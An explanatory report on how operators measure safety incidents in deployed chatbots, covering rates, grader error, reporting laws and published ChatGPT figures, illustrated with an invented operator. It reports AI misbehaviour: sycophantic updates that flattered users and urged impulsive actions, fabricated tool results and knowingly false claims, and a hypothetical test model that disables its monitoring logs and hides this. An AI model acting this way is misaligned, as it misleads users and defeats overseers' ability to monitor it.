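# Safety incident metrics for deployed generative AI: incident rates, severity, time to detection and time to resolution

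## How outputs become incident figures

Companies that run generative AI services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, track how often those services behave badly and how quickly staff fix the problems. The operator is the organisation that runs a service and is responsible for its behaviour. An output is one reply by the model, and a violating output is one that breaks the operator's written policy, whether or not it hurts anyone. An incident is an occurrence that the operator opens a case for, names and responds to, and it may cover one output or millions. A serious incident is one that meets a legal threshold for reporting to an authority.

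Operators describe incidents with four measures. An incident rate divides a count of incidents or violating outputs by an amount of use, the denominator. A severity distribution gives the number of incidents at each level of harm. Time to detection runs from the start of the bad behaviour to the first signal of it, and time to resolution runs from when the operator learns of an incident to a stated end point. Reports often give the two times as averages, MTTD (mean time to detection) and MTTR, but the R in MTTR is ambiguous. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary for internet engineers, lists repair, recover, restore, resolve and respond as possible meanings.

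All four measures are older than generative AI. The incident rate comes mostly from content moderation. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined "prevalence" as the share of all content views that are of violating content, because a post that a million people see in ten minutes does far more damage than one that ten people see in thirty minutes. Meta's *Prevalence* keeps that definition, so a prevalence of 0.20% means 20 violating views in every 10,000. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates a similar measure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, each quarter from a sample of views. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting outputs is roughly equivalent to counting views on a social network.

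Workplace safety also had incident rates, and an early way of separating cases by severity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* tells American employers to multiply their number of injuries and illnesses by 200,000 (the hours that 100 full-time staff work in a year) and divide by the hours their own staff worked. A firm with 7 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.5. If 3 of those cases kept someone off work or off their normal duties, its rate for the most serious cases is 1.5. Time to detection comes from security operations, where teams measure how long an intruder goes unnoticed, and time to resolution comes from software reliability, where engineers measure how long a service stays broken.

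### One reply at an invented operator

Fernhill is an invented operator with a general-purpose chatbot. Its model produces 1 billion outputs a month, and 20 in every million truly violate Fernhill's policy. That makes 20,000 violating outputs a month, or about 660 a day. No real operator knows its true rate, but assigning one to Fernhill shows how far each kind of reported figure is from the truth.

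In one of the 20,000, a woman writes that she has felt well for months and has decided to stop taking the tablets her doctor prescribed for epilepsy. The model congratulates her on trusting her own judgement. Fernhill's policy forbids encouraging people to stop prescribed treatment without medical advice, so the reply is a violating output.

Her message first has to pass a filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a typical arrangement, used on its Azure OpenAI cloud service, in which classifiers check the user's prompt and then the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the prompt fails the check, the service returns an error and the model writes nothing, so the attempt leaves no output to count. Her message about the tablets passes because it is harmless in itself.

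The model then writes a reply, which might have been different on a second attempt. Microsoft's security team notes that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. An investigator who replays the woman's message could therefore get a sensible warning about seizures and wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

Next, a filter checks the reply for hate, sex, violence and self-harm. Praise for stopping a medicine does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the reply goes through. On Azure, when a service streams text to the screen as the model writes it, the user may read part of a reply before the filter blocks it. If the filter is down or too slow, the reply goes out unfiltered.

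Whether a reply that the filter stopped halfway counts as an incident depends on where the operator measures, which Gaikwad calls the observation boundary. An operator can measure what comes out of the model or what leaves the application after filtering, and the totals will differ. Under the draft vocabulary, a report must state its boundary and must not add together incidents from different boundaries. Fernhill's 20 per million refers to replies that reached users.

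### The sample and the grader

The woman now has her answer, and nobody at Fernhill knows about it. Fernhill may discover it if it is in a sample of production traffic (real use of the released service, as opposed to tests) sent to a grader, a model or person that labels outputs as violating or not.

Many replies can never enter the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, traffic from other companies' software, OpenAI's coding product, employees, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their production estimates best represent the remaining conversations. Under the same rules, Fernhill's figures would omit the woman's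 reply if she had attached a photo of her prescription.

Most of those exclusions have good reasons, chiefly privacy, but what the missing data contain is unknown. The operator has no access to some of these data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a supply chain in which developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information.

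Graders assess each sampled reply using a fixed list of questions. Williams and colleagues used one grader for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and each grader labelled only the final reply in its excerpt. This works for the epilepsy case, where one reply contains the whole fault, but less well for harms that develop slowly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless on its own while a long conversation, or several conversations, shows a worrying pattern. A fixed list also misses faults that nobody has thought of yet. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour could not be counted in any rate until someone noticed it and wrote a grader for it.

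### Precision and recall

A grader's precision is the share of the outputs it flags that violate policy, and its recall is the share of all violations that it flags. Flagging an acceptable output lowers precision, and missing a violation lowers recall.

Suppose Fernhill runs its grader over every output from the month. The grader catches nine in ten violating outputs and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones.

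| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly violating | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Not violating | 99,998 | 999,880,002 | 999,980,000 |
| Total | 117,998 | 999,882,002 | 1,000,000,000 |

Recall is 18,000 out of 20,000, or 90%. Precision is 18,000 out of 117,998, or about 15%. The other 85% of flags are false alarms, because harmless outputs outnumber violating ones by 50,000 to one and even a tiny error rate on them produces many false flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The disease in that example affects one person in 10,000, which makes it five times as common as Fernhill's violations.

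If Fernhill reported its raw flags, it would publish a rate of 118 per million, almost six times the true rate. The published rate would also be sensitive to small changes in the grader. If the false-alarm rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, perhaps after a minor edit to the grader's instructions, the published rate would climb to 218 per million with no change in what users saw. Statisticians can correct for these errors if they know the error rates.

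### Complaints and reviewers

A company can also learn of a violating output from a complaint. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways to find violations by its chatbot, Claude: automated classifiers that look for particular kinds of violation, and user reports.

The woman with epilepsy is unlikely to complain, since she liked the answer, though her brother might if he reads it. Users tend to report harms they recognise and resent, so complaints miss flattery, plausible falsehoods and help with things the users wanted to do anyway. Complaints about real faults are also mixed with ordinary grumbling. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting worse replies from Claude in early August 2025. The faults were real, but staff could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and opened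 an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

Social networks had the same difficulty, which is one reason they began using random samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a recent sampling system, in which a language model labels a daily sample of views, and argues that safety teams need to know what users experienced as well as what they reported.

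Flags and complaints then go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether it breaks policy, needs closer investigation or can be dismissed. The first obstacle is the number of flags. If Fernhill's reviewers spent two minutes on each of the month's 118,000 flags, the work would take about 25 people working full time. A real operator would be tempted to review only some of them, and the confirmed count would omit any incidents in the rest.

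Reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies to people in serious distress, the experts agreed 71–77% of the time. They were working in their own field, so the disagreement can't be attributed to poor training. Meta may give a sampled post to two reviewers and bring in a third to break a tie. This produces a definite label, but a two-to-one vote is recorded in the statistics the same way as a unanimous one.

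### The incident record and the quarterly figure

If a reviewer confirms the epilepsy reply, it probably won't become an incident by itself. Staff might look for similar replies, find several hundred in which the model praised risky decisions, trace them to an update from the week before, and open one incident record for all of them.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update released on April 25 that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. An incident log could list this update as a single entry, however many conversations it affected.

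A single incident record can also cover several faults. Three separate infrastructure bugs caused the complaints about Claude. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record on the company's public status page with stages marked investigating, monitoring and resolved, was closed with a link to the postmortem on all three. Whether to count this as one incident or three is a bookkeeping choice that directly changes the incident count.

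The true rate was 20 violating outputs per million throughout the month, but Fernhill could report any of several numbers at the end of it. Raw flags give 118 per million. Flags that reviewers confirm give 18 per million, if the reviewers read every flag and make no mistakes. If one violating output in 200 draws a complaint, complaints give 0.1 per million. The incident log contains one incident. A quarterly report built from three such months would have the same spread.

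Some published figures measure a company's enforcement rather than the rate of bad output. Anthropic reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Those numbers could rise because misuse rose or because detection improved. Facebook (2021) made a similar point about its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that the company found before anyone reported it. The rate had passed 97%, but it did not measure what the company had missed.

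### Why the measures fit badly

A program can count web server crashes because they return an error code, but a harmful reply from a model returns the code for success. On Azure, the same success code, 200, accompanies a clean reply, a reply that the filter cut short, and a reply that went out unchecked because the filter had failed. The details attached to the response distinguish those cases, but they don't reveal a harmful reply that the filter misjudged. Somebody outside the model has to look for such replies, and Microsoft's security team warns that operators who haven't set up a way to do so may first hear of an incident from social media.

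Changes in a model's behaviour are also a matter of degree. Gaikwad contrasts an AI service with a network path, which either carries traffic or doesn't, so a single lost packet can reveal a failure. A change in a model's behaviour shows up only across many replies. Suppose Fernhill's violation rate doubles overnight from 20 to 40 per million outputs. A random sample of 100,000 outputs would then contain four violating ones on average instead of two, but about one in seven such samples would contain four or more even if the rate hadn't changed. Fernhill needs more evidence, and how long that takes to collect depends partly on how many replies it grades. The rate also varies between updates. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions account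 for some of that.

A person also has to decide whether anything went wrong. If a model starts refusing more requests, that may be a fault or the intended effect of a new policy. Severity requires judgement too. Microsoft's security team gives the example of a factual error, which matters far more in an answer about medicine than in one about trivia. The reply about the tablets could cause no harm if the woman mentions her plan to a pharmacist, or it could lead to a seizure while she is driving. Fernhill's reviewer has to pick a severity level without knowing which will happen.

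## What counts as an incident

Fernhill's reviewer has confirmed that the reply about the epilepsy tablets broke policy, but whether it was an incident depends on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Some definitions are based on a broken rule, some on behaviour the operator did not intend, and others on harm.

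### Broken rules and unintended behaviour

To identify a violating output, a grader needs only the reply, its context and the operator's written policy, not what the user did next. This makes violating outputs the easiest of these things to count in bulk. But the count depends on the policy. If Fernhill dropped its rule about prescribed treatment, the epilepsy reply would no longer be a violation and the rate would fall, even though the model behaved the same way. For the same reason, operators with different policies can't usefully compare their counts.

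Gaikwad's draft vocabulary defines a broader term, "output behavior incident", as an occurrence in which a service's output departs from what the operator intends while the service returns no error. It need not harm anyone or break a written rule. A chatbot would qualify if it started refusing ordinary requests or giving answers its sources don't support. The departure has to show up in at least one behavioural indicator, such as the refusal rate. Because many indicators are rates over a large number of replies, the epilepsy reply might not qualify by itself, but the faulty update behind it probably would.

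The draft lets operators decide which behaviour they intended, so an operator could defend almost any odd behaviour as deliberate. Gaikwad, its only author, submitted it in August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft is not binding and expires in February 2027.

### Harm to someone

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident by its consequences. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces the definition. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

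- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A "serious AI incident" involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death. The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could have caused harm but didn't. The epilepsy reply is therefore a hazard on the day the model writes it. If the woman has a seizure three months later because she stopped her tablets, the reply becomes part of an incident, and Fernhill can learn this only from someone outside the company.

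The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases that people submit and editors review, accepts alleged harm and near harm. The AIAAIC repository, a similar catalogue, requires a sudden event that becomes public. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 generative AI cases from the two catalogues and noted that both treat an incident as a single event. Harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in either.

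Researchers who use these catalogues still have to decide whether harm occurred. In one case a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the record did not show whether that was the wrong decision. Li and colleagues assumed the worst and coded it as significant harm to the user. They did the same whenever the facts were missing, so their coding is consistent, but some of the harm in their data is presumed.

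### Near misses

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary rulebook for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use a separate category, "issues", for system flaws that have not yet produced an event. For example, a filter that fails on Welsh text is an issue, and it becomes a near miss when a Welsh speaker receives dangerous instructions and happens not to follow them.

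The same near miss is an incident for Wei and Heim and a hazard for the OECD. Under the code, developers don't have to report it separately, but they include data on it as supporting evidence in their report on a related serious incident.

The code's wording is too broad for Fernhill's own log. A large share of its 20,000 violating outputs a month could have led to serious harm with enough bad luck, and a log with thousands of near misses would be useless. Fernhill might instead record a near miss only when it can name the single thing that prevented a serious incident, such as a pharmacist who talked the woman out of stopping her tablets.

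Somebody also has to be willing to report the incident, and a voluntary system works badly if the people who report to it expect a fine. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity, so pilots and other staff had more reason to trust it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it causes, even indirectly, at least one of four results:

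- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. These have to be reported only if they lead to one of the four results.

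The draft also suggests thresholds. Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital and can include a serious psychological illness. To count as serious, damage to property should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The Act itself contains no such limit, so operators that apply it have only the draft to rely on.

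Causation is harder to settle. Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The woman with epilepsy had already decided to stop her tablets when she wrote to the chatbot. The reply caused her seizure in this sense if a warning would have changed her mind, but not if she would have gone ahead whatever it said. Fernhill would have to judge which is more likely, probably without speaking to her.

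Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report incidents. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't high-risk, but a tool for screening job applicants built on the same model would be.

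Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and an incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer (the organisation using the system), becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report first.

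Article 73 also requires a provider that is investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates and changes to log files as examples. An engineer's first instinct during an incident is to roll back the update, so a provider should save the faulty version and its logs before rolling back, and have someone ready to notify the authority quickly.

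Article 73's duty to report has applied since 2 August 2026, but on a plain reading it covers few systems, if any, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is not in that chapter, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. Systems already on the market before the new dates will come under the high-risk regime only if their design later changes significantly, apart from some used by public authorities.

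### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) separately requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. This is the part of the Act most likely to affect a company like Fernhill, if it develops its own model.

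Companies that sign the code of practice must report incidents within a fixed number of days, which Article 55 does not specify: two for incidents involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model played a part is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is optional, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

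### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
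- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

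A seizure after bad advice about tablets fits none of these categories, so an operator could have dozens of users in hospital after such advice and still have no reportable incidents in California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Her office described a 72-hour reporting deadline that starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred.

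Wei and Heim describe an August 2023 regulation in China that requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. This requirement is closer to counting violating outputs than harms.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Clock starts when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | In force, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
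| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | In force |
| EU code of practice | Same as Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | In use, voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Developer discovers the incident | In force |
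| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Clocks that start at awareness

Every deadline in the table runs from when a company learns something, so a company with poor monitoring can report long after the harm and still be on time. Suppose two operators each have a user who goes into hospital on 5 March, and each must report to the authority within 15 days of learning of the case. One learns of it on 6 March and reports on 22 March, a day late but 17 days after the harm. The other has poor monitoring, learns of its case on 1 September and reports on 15 September, a day early but 194 days after the harm.

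The code's 10-day period can start even later. If a developer reads about a death in the news and learns only months afterwards that the person had been using its chatbot, the 10 days run from when it learned about the chatbot use.

The code partly offsets this. Companies that sign it must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users how to report one. The first report must also give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident, so an authority can work out how long the company took to notice it. But the code sets no maximum for that interval. A board that sees "100% of reports filed on time" therefore learns only how quickly the company reports incidents once it knows about them.

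### Five hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on borderline cases. All five of these happen at Fernhill, and in the table we assume that every law covers Fernhill.

1. A faulty update produces 500,000 bad replies, as many violations as Fernhill normally has in 25 months. Three users go into hospital after following the advice.
2. The model writes instructions for a bomb, and a filter blocks the reply before the user sees any of it.
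3. A man asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The model gives the figure printed on the packet, which policy allows. He has kidney disease, which he didn't mention, and he ends up in hospital.
4. During internal testing, an unreleased model switches off the logging that staff use to monitor it and hides that it has done so.
5. Two weeks after Fernhill closes the record on the faulty update, the fault returns. It produces 40,000 more bad replies, and nobody is hurt.

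| Case | Violating outputs | Output behavior incidents (Gaikwad) | OECD incidents | AI Incident Database | EU serious incidents | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faulty update | 500,000 | 1 | 1 or 3 | At least 1, if someone submits it | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Blocked reply | 0 (1 if measured before the filter) | 0 | 0 (a hazard) | 0 | 0 (a near miss at most) | 0 |
| 3. Harm, no rule broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, if someone submits it | 0 or 1 | 0 |
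| 4. Testing failure | 0 | 0 | 0 (a hazard) | 0, unless it becomes public | 0 (a near miss at most) | Possibly 1 |
| 5. Returning fault | 40,000 | 1, or 0 if it continues case 1 | 0 (a hazard) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same events add up to 540,000 violating outputs, one or two output behavior incidents, three or four serious incidents in the EU, and at most one in California. Several cells depend on how one reads the definition.

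In case 1, the three hospital admissions could count as one incident or three under the OECD's wording, which allows "a series of events" to be one incident. The EU definition is based on harm, which suggests three, but the code lets a developer include similar incidents in the report on the first if they occur within the reporting timelines. Suppose Fernhill learns of the first admission on the day it happens, 1 June, and must report it by 16 June. An admission on 10 June can go into the same report. One on 20 June falls outside the 15 days, although the code doesn't make clear whether the four-weekly updates extend the window. An authority can therefore receive fewer reports than there are serious incidents.

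Whether a blocked reply counts as an incident depends on the observation boundary. Gaikwad's draft would count one only if it is part of a wider change in the model's behaviour and the operator measures before the filter.

The painkiller case shows how two similar-looking definitions differ. The OECD definition covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, while the AI Act requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and this model did what Fernhill intended. The Commission's draft would also exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors. But Fernhill could easily have foreseen that some people who ask about painkillers have kidney disease, and the code requires a report when a model's "involvement" leads to serious harm, so a cautious operator would report the case.

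In case 4, nobody outside the company saw anything and nobody was hurt. Most definitions therefore do not cover it, even though many safety researchers would consider it the most alarming of the five. It could be reportable in California, where the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no injury, but only if Fernhill concluded that its test was not designed to provoke the deception and that the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

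Under Gaikwad's draft, the returning fault could be either a recurrence or a continuation of the original incident. An incident is a recurrence if the operator has already closed an earlier one of the same class, and a continuation if the fault returns because staff removed a temporary fix too early. Operators often close the record once users see normal behaviour again, while the temporary fix is still in place. If Fernhill did that and then removed the fix, both definitions would apply.

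### Rules to fix in advance

Even under a single definition, the count depends on how an operator groups events. Suppose one update reaches Fernhill's website, phone app and business customers, and causes two faults in all three: flattery and needless refusals. Fernhill could count one incident (by update), two (by fault), three (by product) or six (by fault and product). Each count is defensible, so Fernhill has to choose a method before the quarter starts, because an operator that chooses afterwards can pick the number it prefers.

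Fernhill's rules might read as follows:

- Count violating outputs and incidents separately, and never add them together.
- Count only what reaches users. Keep separate logs of replies that filters blocked and of failures in testing, and check both against the legal triggers.
- Open an incident when reviewers confirm 100 violating outputs with an apparent common cause within a week, or a single output linked to actual harm, whether or not it broke policy.
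- Merge cases that share a cause, even across products. While the cause is unknown, group cases that show the same change in behaviour and began at about the same time.
- If an investigation finds more than one cause, split the record and correct any count already published.
- If a fault returns because staff removed a temporary fix, reopen the old record. Otherwise open a new incident and mark it as a recurrence.
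- Record near misses separately, each with the reason that no serious harm occurred.
- Count serious incidents by harmed person, even when several share one report to an authority.
- Assign each incident to the quarter in which the bad behaviour began, and revise old quarters when a late discovery changes them.

The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, and a smaller operator would need a lower one. Merging incidents by cause is a more serious weakness, because some investigations never find the cause. An operator that investigates poorly could leave two faults in one record indefinitely and so report fewer incidents than a more diligent competitor.

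The rule on recurrences also needs a fixed list of incident classes. A bad reply about insulin in May is a recurrence of the epilepsy fault from March if "bad medical advice" is one class, but a new kind of incident if Fernhill has a class for each type of medicine. Gaikwad notes that finer classes can lower the share of incidents that count as recurrences even if operators prevent no incidents, and the draft forbids comparing those shares across different classification schemes.

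## Incidents per million outputs and the choice of denominator

Once Fernhill has fixed its counting rules, it can divide a count by an amount of use:

rate per million = (violating outputs ÷ all outputs) × 1,000,000

Fernhill had 20,000 violating outputs out of 1 billion in a month, a rate of 20 per million. It opened only one incident that month, or 0.001 per million outputs, and a second would have doubled the rate. Rates per million therefore work better for violating outputs than for incidents, which are easier to read as a plain count when there are only a handful.

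### Risky requests and failures

The incident rate depends on the share of requests that are risky (the arrival rate) and the share of those risky requests that get a violating output (the failure rate). Multiplying the two gives the rate of violations from risky requests. A few more violations come from requests that looked harmless.

Suppose 1,000 in every million requests to Fernhill are risky, and the model fails on 1.5% of them. That makes 15 violating outputs per million, and ordinary requests produce another 5. The table shows what happens if a television drama about suicide doubles the number of risky requests, if an update halves the failure rate, and if both happen in the same month.

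| Month | Risky requests per million | Failure rate | Violations from risky requests | Violations from other requests | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Drama | 2,000 | 1.5% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Update | 1,000 | 0.75% | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Both | 2,000 | 0.75% | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The drama raises the rate by 75% although the model hasn't changed. When both things happen, the model fails half as often on risky requests but the total stays the same, so an operator that tracks only the total would miss both changes.

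The split also depends on which messages Fernhill classes as risky. The filter did not flag the woman's message about her epilepsy tablets, so the model's reply to her counts among the 5 incidents per million outputs that came from unflagged messages. If Fernhill classed every message about prescribed medicine as risky, the arrival rate of risky messages would jump. The failure rate on them would probably fall, because the model answers most messages about prescribed medicine well. The total would still be 20 incidents per million outputs.

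In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the amount of use from the failure rate, working from outside the companies. They estimated that conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of failures rose by a factor of 1.7, but the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

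Those totals are probably much too high. No public source had the data, so the researchers combined ChatGPT's user numbers, each company's share of web traffic and OpenAI's test results. OpenAI picked the test conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, but the researchers' model still gave only a 59% chance that exposure had grown while the failure rate fell.

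An operator can compare models' incident rates more reliably by holding the requests constant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a test in which the old and new models each wrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Disallowed sexual content rose from about 500 per million replies with the old model to about 700 with the new one, while bad responses on mental health fell from about 300 to about 200. Both models answered the same requests, so a change in what users asked can't explain the differences.

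Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 complete conversations from two different periods. Although the same model wrote the new replies, the rate in the most affected category differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the periods. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the users, since the older conversations contained earlier replies by GPT-5.2.

### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Converted to a common scale, they are:

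| Possible sign | Per million weekly users | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 700 | 100 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 1,500 | 500 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 1,500 | 300 |

These are arrival rates, which describe the people who came to ChatGPT and what they wrote. They would be the same even if the model had handled every conversation perfectly, so the figure of 0.07% of users (the 700 in the table) does not measure the share that ChatGPT harmed.

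OpenAI reported failures in production traffic only as relative changes. It estimated that, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5, the updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% less often both on psychosis and mania and on suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less often on emotional reliance. A 65% cut could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the published figures don't show which.

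The user figures are higher than the message figures because one flagged message is enough to count a user for the whole week. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, the figures for psychosis and mania would imply about seven flagged messages for each flagged user. The two suicide figures aren't directly comparable, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

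The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. With a stable user base, a weekly share of 0.07% could mean a yearly share of 0.07% if the same people were affected every week, or about 3.6% if different people were affected each week.

### Published rates

The most detailed production rates come from Williams and colleagues, who gave them per 100,000 assistant turns. A turn is one output, so multiplying by ten gives the rate per million outputs:

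| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 694 | 530 | 887 | 1,102 |
| Harassment | 320 | 704 | 560 | 634 |
| Hate | 114 | 380 | 178 | 390 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 352 | 197 | 249 | 159 |
| Graphic violence | 77 | 113 | 114 | 137 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 24 | 94 | 72 | 123 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 310 | 236 | 132 | 114 |
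| Extremism | 1 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Self-harm | 56 | 55 | 50 | 37 |

The figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they reply. Like all the study's ChatGPT figures, they leave out business customers, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, among other traffic.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content more than doubled, the rate of sexual content rose by about a quarter, and the rate of self-harm content fell by about a quarter. The fall in self-harm content is weak evidence of a real change, because the GPT-5.2 figure comes from only about 10 flagged replies. The rise in hateful content could be due to the model, its users or OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions.

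For GPT-5.4 the nine categories add up to about 2,740 per million, or slightly less if some replies fall into two categories, but they cover only disallowed content. Williams and colleagues also counted replies in which the model presented something as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it wasn't, and found 3,223 per million, more than all nine categories together. False statements about tools, such as inventing the result of a search, rose from 650 per million for GPT-5.2 to 2,068 for GPT-5.4. An operator that published only a "harmful content rate" would leave out both kinds of reply.

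Fernhill's 20 per million measures something different from OpenAI's much higher rates, which count graders' labels without correcting for errors. Fernhill's raw flags came to 118 per million.

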